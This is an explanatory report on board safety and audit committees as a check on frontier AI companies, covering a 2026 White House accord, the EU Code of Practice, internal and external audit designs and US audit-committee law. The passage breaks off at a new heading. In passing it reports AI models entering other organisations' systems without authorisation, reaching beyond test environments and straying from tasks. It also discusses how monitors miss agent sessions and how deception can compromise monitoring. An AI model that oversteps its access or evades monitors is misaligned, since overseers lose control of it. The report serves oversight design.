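# Board audit committees as a check on AI companies

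## What an audit committee does and what AI companies have agreed to

An audit committee is a small group of company directors who oversee the company's financial reporting, the internal controls behind it, and the auditors who check both. Listed companies and banks in many countries must have one. On 29 September 2026, executives of six US technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to set up similar oversight of the safety of their AI models. Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board receives reports from internal and external auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. Companies use different names for such committees, so this report uses "safety committee" for any board committee that receives reports on AI safety and security controls.

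### Boards, management and committees

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, often around ten people who meet several times a year. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, sets the pay of the top executives and approves the largest decisions. The executives, or management, run the company from day to day. They draw up budgets, hire staff, build products and decide when a product is ready to sell.

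Some directors are also executives of the company, most often the chief executive. An independent director holds no executive post and has no tie to the company that would compromise their judgment, such as a recent job there or a large consulting contract. Stock exchanges, bank regulators and a company's own bylaws may each define independence differently.

NACD (2026), the association of US corporate directors, warned that boards and management often have little shared understanding of where strategy ends and execution starts, and that this can weaken oversight. The problem is more serious in safety work, because directors who choose a company's safeguards themselves will later have to judge their own choice.

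A full board has a few hours per meeting for everything from acquisitions to executive pay. A committee of three or four directors can read a long technical report, question the specialists who wrote it, and return to the same problem the next month. The chief executive also usually sits on the board, and so is present when it discusses whether the company's product is safe. A committee made up only of independent directors can talk to the auditors without executives in the room.

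The board sets a committee's powers, normally in a written charter, so two committees with the same name can have very different powers. One might be able to hire its own experts and block a decision, while the other can only make recommendations to the full board.

### Controls and the people who test them

A control is a procedure or technical measure that prevents or detects a specified problem. In financial reporting, for example, a manufacturer's software might reject any sale without a shipping document. If the company is slightly short of its annual sales target, this control stops a sales manager from recording a sale on 30 December when the goods won't ship until 4 January and the sale belongs to the following year. Management designed the control and operates it.

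Internal audit is a team inside the company that tests whether controls work and reports to the board, not only to management. For example, its staff might check sixty December sales and discover that someone overrode the software in five of them. They record the defect, and the recorded defect is called a finding. The external auditor, an outside accounting firm, tests the control and the sales figure separately and publishes an opinion on the accounts. That opinion provides assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence that a claim or control holds, given by someone other than the person responsible for it.

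Both sets of auditors bring the five overrides to the audit committee. The finance chief, whose bonus may depend on the sales figure, has more reason than the committee's independent directors to call them harmless. The directors ask who allowed the overrides and give the finance department until March to disable the override function. Remediation, the repair of the defect, is complete only when someone has checked it, so internal audit tests another sixty sales in April.

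No committee member ever looked at a shipping document. Everything the directors knew came from people who had, and if those people had missed the overrides or softened the finding to please the finance chief, the committee would have had nothing to act on.

An AI company's own controls might include a filter that blocks requests for help in making a pathogen and a monitor that disconnects an AI agent when the agent strays outside its task. Auditors can test these controls roughly as they test accounting software, by trying them many times and counting the failures. It is much less clear how many failures are too many, because AI evaluators have no rulebook as old or detailed as the accounting rules on, for example, when to record a sale.

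### The four layers of the accord

The accord has one page of commitments and a second page of signatures. President Trump signed it with chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to a series of incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

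The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted most of the text, which has four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company puts "robust internal controls" around its frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment), in training and in deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into technical systems or entering them in unintended ways.
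2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people in the other three layers and hears from them.

The committee's role is to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that operate the controls, the internal auditors, and the external auditors and evaluators, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

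Reports from all of these people are useful because they can contradict one another. If the team that runs a monitor reports that it catches every stray agent, and an outside evaluator reports slipping one past it, the committee has both documents and can question both authors. But the text does not guarantee this, because no clause requires the reports to reach the directors unedited or the directors to meet the auditors without executives present.

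"Ensure" is a strong verb for directors, who cannot repair a model themselves. They can set deadlines, demand a retest, take the matter to the full board and, in the end, get executives replaced. The internal team in the second layer has the same duty to see problems fixed. In financial practice, management makes the repairs while internal auditors test and follow up, so that nobody checks their own repairs. A company could, however, satisfy the accord's wording with a team that both repairs models and tests the repairs.

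In the second and third layers, the internal team and the outside auditor both examine whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company decides that its monitor should review one agent session in a hundred. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does this and report that the control operates as intended, without considering whether one in a hundred is enough. Financial auditors examine the design of a control as well as its operation. An AI auditor might well do the same, but the accord's wording does not commit a company to asking for it.

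"Auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An evaluator typically tests a model, for instance by trying to get dangerous help from it. An auditor typically checks whether a company followed its own procedures and whether they worked. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture suggests how a company might combine the two. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reported that Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will test models and safeguards through "embedded evaluators", who work inside the AI company with access close to that of employees and can see training, development and release decisions. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The developer remains responsible for safety. The same report noted that the field has no established standards for how much evaluators may see, how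 they report or who funds them.

For some companies, it is also unclear which board "the board of directors" means. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that xAI is now part of SpaceX and Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet. In both cases, the board with real authority is the parent company's, whose directors also oversee a rocket or advertising business. AP also pointed out that the companies already take some of the measures or had promised them before. Some of the companies did have board safety committees before the accord.

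### What the accord leaves undefined

Independence is the largest gap. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the accord sets no test for who counts as an independent auditor and requires no qualifications, and the government neither selects nor approves the firms. The company will choose and pay its own examiner. Financial auditing works the same way, and this does not make a serious examination impossible, but financial auditing has rules about who may choose the auditor and what else the auditor may sell to the client. The accord also sets no test for an "independent" committee. The term could mean that every member is an independent director under stock exchange rules, or merely that the committee is separate from management.

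Auditors also have no standard to audit against. Business Standard noted that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies are instead to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices among themselves. Until they do, two auditors could test the same safeguard in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, and a committee would have no agreed basis for choosing between them.

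None of the four layers includes the power to stop a release. Such a power would matter because, according to Mondaq's commentary, a company can have enormous financial incentives to release a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks. A committee can raise those risks with the directors who oversee management. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, and it sets no deadline for having the problem "remediated". A company could therefore release a model, repair the defect months later, and still maintain that it had kept its word.

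The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the audit reports, or even a summary of them, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. Some US states have separately begun to legislate on audits and disclosure. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. No federal agency supervises compliance, though Trump suggested that a group of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP.

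Some of this vagueness is defensible. The Mondaq commentary argued that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model, because the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. That is a fair reason to leave testing methods open, but a much weaker one for omitting rules on independence, publication and the committee's powers. A rule that the auditor may not hold shares in the company, or that the committee must publish a yearly summary, would not go out of date with the next model.

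The signatories presented the text as unfinished. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start", and the accord says that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, rejected the approach itself. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Trump explained his trust in self-policing by saying that it is "very hard" for somebody to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex. Any outside auditor will face the same difficulty.

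### The dates set in December 2026

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They got some on 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced the task force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead in AI. It is therefore not a safety regulator, although it has taken on the accord's timetable.

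The White House announced the result in a statement on X. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report, quoted its main terms:

| Date | What the companies are to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will implement internal technical controls | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | "committed" |
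| 31 January 2027 | Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim" |

The wording on the board committee is the softest of the four. A company whose committee has not met by 1 February will have missed a target without breaking a promise. However, The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that the companies "must" hold the meeting.

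The announcement due in December concerns a plan. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the statement as promising "a roadmap and timeline" for controls that monitor alignment in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company can meet that deadline by producing a document, before it has built the controls.

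The order of the dates is a little odd. The auditor is hired by the end of December, up to a month before the minimum standards are ready, and so may start work with no agreed standards to measure the company against. The committee may not meet until a month after the hiring. If a company has no such committee yet, management will very likely have picked the auditor before the directors who are supposed to oversee the auditor first meet. At a US listed company, the audit committee appoints the financial auditor so that management does not choose its own.

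The directors will also have little to examine at a first meeting in late January. They can check that a team exists, that an auditor is under contract and that the standards are written down. Findings, and evidence that problems were fixed, will take longer. Under the December wording, the meeting is a review of compliance with the accord, a narrower task than the continuing oversight in the accord's fourth layer.

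The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls, according to the statement as reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The companies and the White House have therefore acknowledged that an audit standard is missing, and the work of developing one will be coordinated through the industry's own association. The accord remains nonbinding even though the deadlines are official, according to a Semafor report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

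### What the EU's Code of Practice requires of boards

Most of the six had already made a more detailed promise to European regulators about their boards. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. The Code's safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones.

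Companies that sign this chapter undertake to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. They have to assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces the risks. This sits with the board, in the Code's terms the "management body in its supervisory function", or with another suitable independent body.
- Ownership, which means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents.
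- Support and monitoring of that work.
- Assurance to the board, or to the other independent body, about whether the company's processes and measures are adequate. Internal assurance is the norm, with external assurance "as appropriate".

The Code also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance, in which a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees risk management and named executives own the risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent. Smaller companies may give the oversight to a single board member. The board must also oversee resources, so that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies describe how they allocate responsibilities in a safety framework that they submit to the AI Office, the Commission's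 supervisor for these models.

The Code is stronger than the accord on one point of substance, because assurance under the Code concerns whether the safeguards are adequate. An internal auditor who found a monitor reliably reviewing one session in a hundred would still have to consider whether that was enough. An outside authority also receives the company's account of who is responsible for what. Other parts of the Code are loose. It lists internal and external assurance providers among the levels of the organisation only "if available", and much of the rest depends on what suits the company's structure. A signatory may release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable, but the Code does not reserve that judgment for the board committee.

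Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and Nvidia was not on the list of signatories the Commission published that August. The accord's single sentence about a board committee is therefore a new commitment for Meta, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted a fuller version of it more than a year earlier.

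## How reports to a board committee are meant to create accountability

Executives know far more about their company than the directors who oversee them. They work there full-time, see incident reports as they come in and can question any engineer. A non-executive director works part-time and depends mostly on what the executives choose to send. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, calls this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another who knows more and has different interests. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but executives may tell it what they think it wants to hear.

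A board can end up misinformed even if nobody lies. The people who build an AI model often test it too, and they want to release it soon. Schuett points out that they may play down a worrying result without noticing. Each manager who passes the result upwards has a similar reason to soften it. An engineer could write that two of eight safety tests failed, and the board could end up reading on a slide that testing is nearly complete.

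OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned within days. Schuett treats the episode as a cautionary example but warns that many details were not public and that it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit team would have changed.

A safety committee should give directors information that management does not control. Fixing a defect then takes several more steps, and the defect can get lost at any of them.

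### Following a defect to its repair

An imaginary AI company has promised its safety committee that a monitor reviews every session in which an AI agent can reach the internet. An engineering team then launches a browsing tool for agents and forgets to connect it to the monitor, so about 3% of sessions now run unreviewed.

The monitor's log won't show the gap, because the unreviewed sessions were never recorded there. To detect the gap, an auditor has to compare the log with a separate record, such as the billing data for all agent sessions. This takes time, access to more than one system, and the skill to know which records to compare.

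The auditor then has to get the finding to the committee. The head of product, who wants to keep the tool running, may ask to see the draft and suggest calling the gap "minor". For the finding to reach the committee unchanged, executives must not be able to edit the report or control the auditor's pay and job. Researchers have run experiments to test how much the reporting line changes what auditors are willing to write.

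The directors also have to understand what they read. A director who reads that the monitor covers 97% of sessions may not realize that the missing 3% are all of the sessions with the newest and least tested tool. The committee needs reports in plain language, and either technical knowledge among its members or an adviser who answers to it. Too much reporting can also make understanding harder. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which boards can suffer when many checkers report to them without coordinating.

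The committee could then have the tool switched off until the gap is fixed, set a deadline for the fix while the tool keeps running, or accept the gap. These decisions require authority and, often, a willingness to cost the company money. Audit committees at US listed companies have some powers by law, but a safety committee generally has only the powers the board grants it.

Remediation requires an owner, a budget and a date. The engineers might connect this one tool to the monitor in an afternoon, but changing the launch process so that no future tool can skip the monitor takes longer. A committee that asks only about the current finding will probably get only the quick fix. To verify the fix, someone outside the engineering team has to repeat the original comparison of records, ideally after the next tool has launched.

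Finally, whoever was responsible should face a consequence. If the head of product knew about the gap and launched anyway, the board can cut that executive's bonus or replace them, provided someone recorded who decided what. This comes too late to help with the present defect, but it matters for the next one because a manager who is never penalized for skipping checks does best by skipping them and repairing whatever the auditors happen to find.

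### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 100 defects serious enough to need the committee's attention. The chances below are invented, and each applies only to the defects that got through the previous step.

| Step | What it requires | Invented chance | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Access, skill and time | 0.8 | 80 |
| Reporting | A channel that management cannot edit | 0.8 | 64 |
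| Understanding | Technical knowledge and a clear report | 0.7 | 45 |
| Decision | Authority and willingness to use it | 0.9 | 40 |
| Verified repair | An owner, a deadline and an outside retest | 0.8 | 32 |

Each step works most of the time, but all five must work for a defect to be repaired, so the company repairs only about a third of the defects (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.32). The calculation omits consequences for those responsible because they would change the chances for later defects.

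An outside auditor could also report half of all defects to the committee, independently of the internal team. The internal team reports 64 of the 100 defects and the auditor reports half of the other 36, so the committee learns of 82. Each of these has about a 0.5 chance of getting through the three remaining steps, so the company repairs about 41 defects, nine more than without the auditor.

That gain depends on the two channels failing for different reasons. If the 20 defects the internal team never detected leave no trace in the company's logs, and the outside auditor works from the same logs, the auditor still reports 50 defects, but all of them come from the other 80. The internal team has already reported 64 of those, and the auditor picks up ten of the 16 that the team detected but could not get past management. The committee hears about 74 defects, the company repairs about 37, and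 the gain shrinks from nine repairs to five. An outside auditor who read only the internal team's reports to the committee would not tell the committee about any additional defects.

The later steps also limit repairs: even if every defect reached the committee, the company would repair only about 50 of the 100. With no outside auditor, raising the directors' chance of understanding a report from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring repairs to about 41, as much as the independent second channel did. A company that pays for more audits while its committee lacks expertise may be spending its money on the wrong thing.

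Real chances would not be this simple. A glaring defect is easier to detect and explain, while one that embarrasses a powerful executive is harder to report and act on. Engineers also repair many defects without any director hearing of them. Still, the arithmetic shows why we can infer little about how many defects get repaired from the existence of a committee or an auditor.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

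Schuett addresses the early steps, in which information has to reach the board. He bases his argument on the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing up risk management. Under it, the teams that build and run a product also manage its risks, and risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. Internal audit stays out of operations and reports to the board. The chief risk officer gives the board an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust that estimate.

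When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function, based on public information. The accord's signatories have since agreed to form an internal team, which could be an internal audit function, but the accord's wording would equally fit a team of risk specialists working for an executive. Only internal audit in Schuett's sense would give the committee a source of information outside management.

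Schuett thinks such auditors could help by finding where the company's risk management does not work. For example, they could examine how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for, and sit in on discussions of test results to challenge convenient interpretations. Developers have also published policies under which they would pause if their safeguards fell short. Because a pause is so expensive, he expects them to be tempted to comply only superficially, and he would have auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether this is happening.

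The board would also get a more accurate picture of the risks it is responsible for, and employees would have somewhere to take concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. Internal audit could take the matter to the board without sending sensitive details outside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

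Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks of internal audits. They slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have added weeks or months. He regards such a delay as good for society and possibly for the company. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. And few people know both AI and auditing, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

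The case rests largely on analogy. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these studies concern ordinary companies, where auditors have established methods. He acknowledges that no internal audit methodology exists for frontier AI.

### Choices in setting up the team

A company persuaded by Schuett would still have to decide what its auditors examine, who employs them, how often they carry out audits and what they may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options. The reporting lines it describes follow professional standards. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan, the board approves it, and the results go to the board or its audit committee. The auditors are separate from the product and safety teams, and their incentives do not depend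 on releasing models.

The auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions:

- Audits of the model ask, for instance, whether a test for dangerous capabilities reflects how the model really behaves. They give the most direct evidence about the danger, but they need scarce specialists, can hold up releases and go out of date quickly.
- Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. The unmonitored browsing tool belongs here. Auditors can borrow many of their methods from ordinary IT and cybersecurity work.
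- Audits of governance ask whether the right people made a decision with the right information. They are the cheapest and cause the least disruption.

Governance audits can mislead a board committee, though their low cost makes them tempting. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities in its systems unpatched, and attackers exploited them. A committee that received only governance audits might have concluded that the company was well run.

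Internal auditors employed by the company know it well and can see sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may dismiss their work as the company checking itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about how the company works and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which the company employs a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

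Most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. That may suit board procedures, but the computing power used to train AI models has doubled roughly every six months, so a yearly audit of a model's safeguards could describe a model that the company has already replaced. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after serious incidents, quick reviews that take six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks, which also need auditing.

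How much auditors can conclude depends on what they are allowed to see. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, interviews and incident records show what its staff do, and logs and test results show what its systems do. Without the last two kinds of evidence, an auditor can say that a control looks well designed but not that it works. Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors without technical access should explain what was missing and offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" expected of a full audit.

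They rate the cost of each option only as high, medium or low, so a board could use the ratings to compare designs but not to set a budget.

### What outside auditors can and cannot conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives dollar estimates for the cost of external audits, but describes them as loose and highly uncertain. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which state how deeply an auditor has looked and therefore how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusions.

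| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; test access to versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
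| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; significant safety gaps; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
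| 4, very high | Continuous checks that assume active deception; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |

At Level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A director could easily take this to mean that the system is safe, although a more skilled or patient tester might find such evidence. A Level 2 auditor could also confirm, after repeating some of the company's tests, that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. An auditor would need Level 3 to say that the company had carried out no large training run in secret. Level 4 would support such a claim even about a company trying hard to cheat,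 and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties.

In the imaginary company, a Level 1 audit would probably miss the unmonitored browsing tool, because auditors at that level accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They are outsiders who rely on the company's own data, as in the second version of the worked example. Level 2 auditors would find the gap if they happened to sample sessions from the new tool.

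METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first Level 1 audits. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, and did not directly inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. It identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. A committee can use a report like this if its members know how much of the evidence came from the company.

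Even a thorough, accurate audit of one system can leave the directors with a false picture of the company. The public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while an internal model with wider permissions has few, or the company may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies, and want each conclusion to lapse when the conditions behind it change. They also recommend that the board receive the full report and the public receive a summary.

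They proposed Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected Level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought Levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily, but called both dates uncertain. Cost does not look like the main obstacle at the lower levels, since a $1 million audit is small beside the billions that Anthropic and Accenture expect to put into their evaluation partnership.

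### The lack of agreed criteria

An auditor compares what a company does with a statement of what it should do. In the imaginary company the comparison is easy, because management promised to review every session and reviewed 97%. If management had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the head of product could have argued that 97% was appropriate, and the auditor's disagreement would have been only a difference of opinion.

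Brundage and colleagues conclude that frontier AI has no universally accepted audit criteria with enough detail. Auditors can still use established IT and security frameworks to examine passwords, logs and incident response, and professional auditing standards help with questions about governance. An early standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, covers such matters as independence, access and conflicts of interest. But the field has not agreed on how to answer questions specific to AI, such as how hard a tester must try before concluding that a model cannot help to make a weapon, or how often a safeguard may fail before the company should withhold the model.

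For now, an auditor can test whether a company follows its own safety policy. This is useful because a company that breaks its own rules is unlikely to meet anyone else's. But the company writes the policy, so it can make compliance easier by promising less.

Writing better criteria is difficult partly because the systems change so fast. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that ChatGPT received a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images in less than a year. An audit standard written for its first release would have missed much of what it could do by the end of 2023. Detailed criteria can also leak into training, so that a model improves on the known tests but not elsewhere. Looser criteria, however, let a company choose the auditor who interprets them most generously.

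Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising audit standards and involves regulators and the public as well as developers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind a similar body that would also inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of US listed companies. They would keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods change.

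Both proposals depend on the board's independence from the companies. Manheim and colleagues worried in particular that the Frontier Model Forum could let the industry keep control of the standards. The six signatories have since agreed to coordinate through the Forum. Any standard-setter would need developers' knowledge, but if developers also have the final say, a committee will be comparing its company with a standard the company helped write.

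### A safety committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Fan and Nguyen study OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and propose that state corporate law require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee. The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or other private companies. It would have responsibilities for safety audits similar to those of an audit committee.

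Fan and Nguyen argue that unusual corporate structures have not settled the conflict between safety and commercial pressure. OpenAI had a nonprofit board in charge of a commercial business, yet safety researchers kept leaving, including the two leaders of its Superalignment team, created in 2023 to work on AI safety. Fan and Nguyen take the departures as a sign that the structure was ineffective. The departures show that people close to the work had lost confidence, but they are weaker evidence that a board committee would help, since a committee of three might have heard the same complaints and sided with management.

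Fan and Nguyen concede that the rule would cost money that startups need for building models, but argue that safety justifies the expense. Three directors would cost little for an AI company, so most of the expense would come from the audits they commission. Recruiting the directors looks harder. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the US venture capital association could publish a list of willing candidates, since people in that world all know of each other. That closeness also makes independence difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave few candidates.

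The requirement for expertise is the most useful part of the proposal, because the directors' understanding was the weakest step in the worked example and the accord does not require committee members to know anything about AI. A legal duty would also be harder to abandon than a voluntary one when a committee became inconvenient. But the proposal would not fill all of the accord's gaps. Fan and Nguyen wrote it for startups, so it would not cover Google, Meta or Nvidia, and a committee of experts would still depend on whoever reported findings to it.

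### Does internal audit become safety-washing?

Manheim and colleagues argue that internal auditing "can easily become" safety-washing, or looking safe without being safe, when outsiders have no say in which concerns the auditors must address. They point out that nobody would accept a company that refused an outside audit of its accounts, saying it had done enough checking itself, or one that set its own accounting standards.

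They also describe how it could happen without bad faith. A developer tests a model, finds a dangerous behaviour, trains it away and tests again until the model passes. Each repair may be sensible, but the final report gives the passing result and omits how many failures came before it. The model may still have the underlying ability, which someone could draw out by wording a request differently. They argue that financial auditors report a material misrepresentation even after the company corrects it, because a company that misled them once may have done so elsewhere.

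Schuett accepts much of this. He wants external auditors to complement internal audit, thinks regulation will eventually be necessary, and acknowledges the concern that an organisation may gain more legitimacy from being seen to be audited than from the substance of the audit. He also tells developers that the first to set up internal audit would get most of the publicity. This is an awkward selling point because a ceremonial team would earn much of the same publicity for less money.

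Gomez and colleagues reply that outside specialists should join the internal team for the most important audits, and that staff should not audit controls they recently helped to design. These measures make the audits more credible but don't fully answer the objection, because the company still chooses the specialists and may restrict what they see.

Internal audit reports are easier to defend as information for a board's safety committee than as assurance for the public. Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit on its own as independent enough to provide credible assurance, and the objection is right on that point, because a company that cites its internal audit as proof of safety is asking the public to take its word. A safety committee can question the auditors, ask for their working papers and replace their head if the board has given it that power. Without internal auditors,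 the committee would know less, because it would have to rely on management and on an outside firm that depends on management for much of its access.

Safety-washing inside the company remains a danger, and Manheim and colleagues offer a way to look for it. They insist that it must be possible to fail an audit, and that auditors should report failures even when the company has already repaired them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies fix problems before the results are published. Whatever the public sees, the committee needs the original findings along with the repairs, because a clean final report can hide a long list of failures that were caught late. Manheim and colleagues would expect a responsible company's own monitoring to catch some failures before the auditors arrive, and they treat the absence of any as a warning sign. A committee that has gone a year without a serious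 finding should ask its auditors what they were unable to examine.

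## The rules for audit committees in listed companies and banks

The audit committee of a US listed company, unlike a safety committee, gets its main powers from federal law. Neither the chief executive nor the other directors can take them away while the company is listed. Congress required these powers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom published false accounts that their auditors approved. Insured banks follow a second, older set of rules. Government examiners also read the bank auditors' reports and can order the banks to fix problems.

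### Rule 10A-3

The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to set minimum standards for audit committees. The SEC adopted them as Rule 10A-3 in a 2003 release, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. Under the rule, stock exchanges must refuse to list, or stop listing, the shares of any company whose audit committee still does not meet the standards after the company has had a chance to correct the problem.

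*Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the current online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), first requires committee members to be independent. Every member must be a director of the company and may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from it apart from directors' pay. The ban also covers fees paid to a director's spouse, or to a law or consulting firm in which the director is a partner. A computer science professor who sat on the committee and also advised the company on chip design for $20,000 a year would not qualify as independent.

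Members also may not be "affiliated" with the company, which rules out anyone who controls it. The rule treats a person as not controlling the company if they hold no more than 10% of any class of its voting shares and are not an executive officer, so a director whose shares are worth a great deal can still count as independent. That is reasonable for overseeing accounts, because shareholders lose money when accounts turn out to be false. It is less suitable for overseeing safety, because a large shareholder may gain as much as any executive from a quick release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares.

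The committee's most valuable power is over the external auditor. The committee appoints the audit firm, sets its fee, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management about financial reporting. If the finance chief wants to count goods shipped in January as December sales and the auditor refuses, the finance chief has to persuade the independent directors and can't quietly look for a more agreeable auditor.

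The committee must also set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about accounting or auditing. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for the auditor and the advisers, and the committee decides how much funding is appropriate. Otherwise, a committee investigating the finance chief might have to ask that same executive for the money.

Rule 10A-3 doesn't require audit committee members to know anything about accounting, but the exchanges require members to be able to read financial statements and at least one to have a stronger financial background. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a company to disclose whether its committee includes a "financial expert" and, if not, why not.

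The rule gives directors powers but can't ensure that they use them well. A committee that meets every formal requirement is in compliance, and the company keeps its listing, even if the committee never asks a difficult question.

### Controlled companies and new listings

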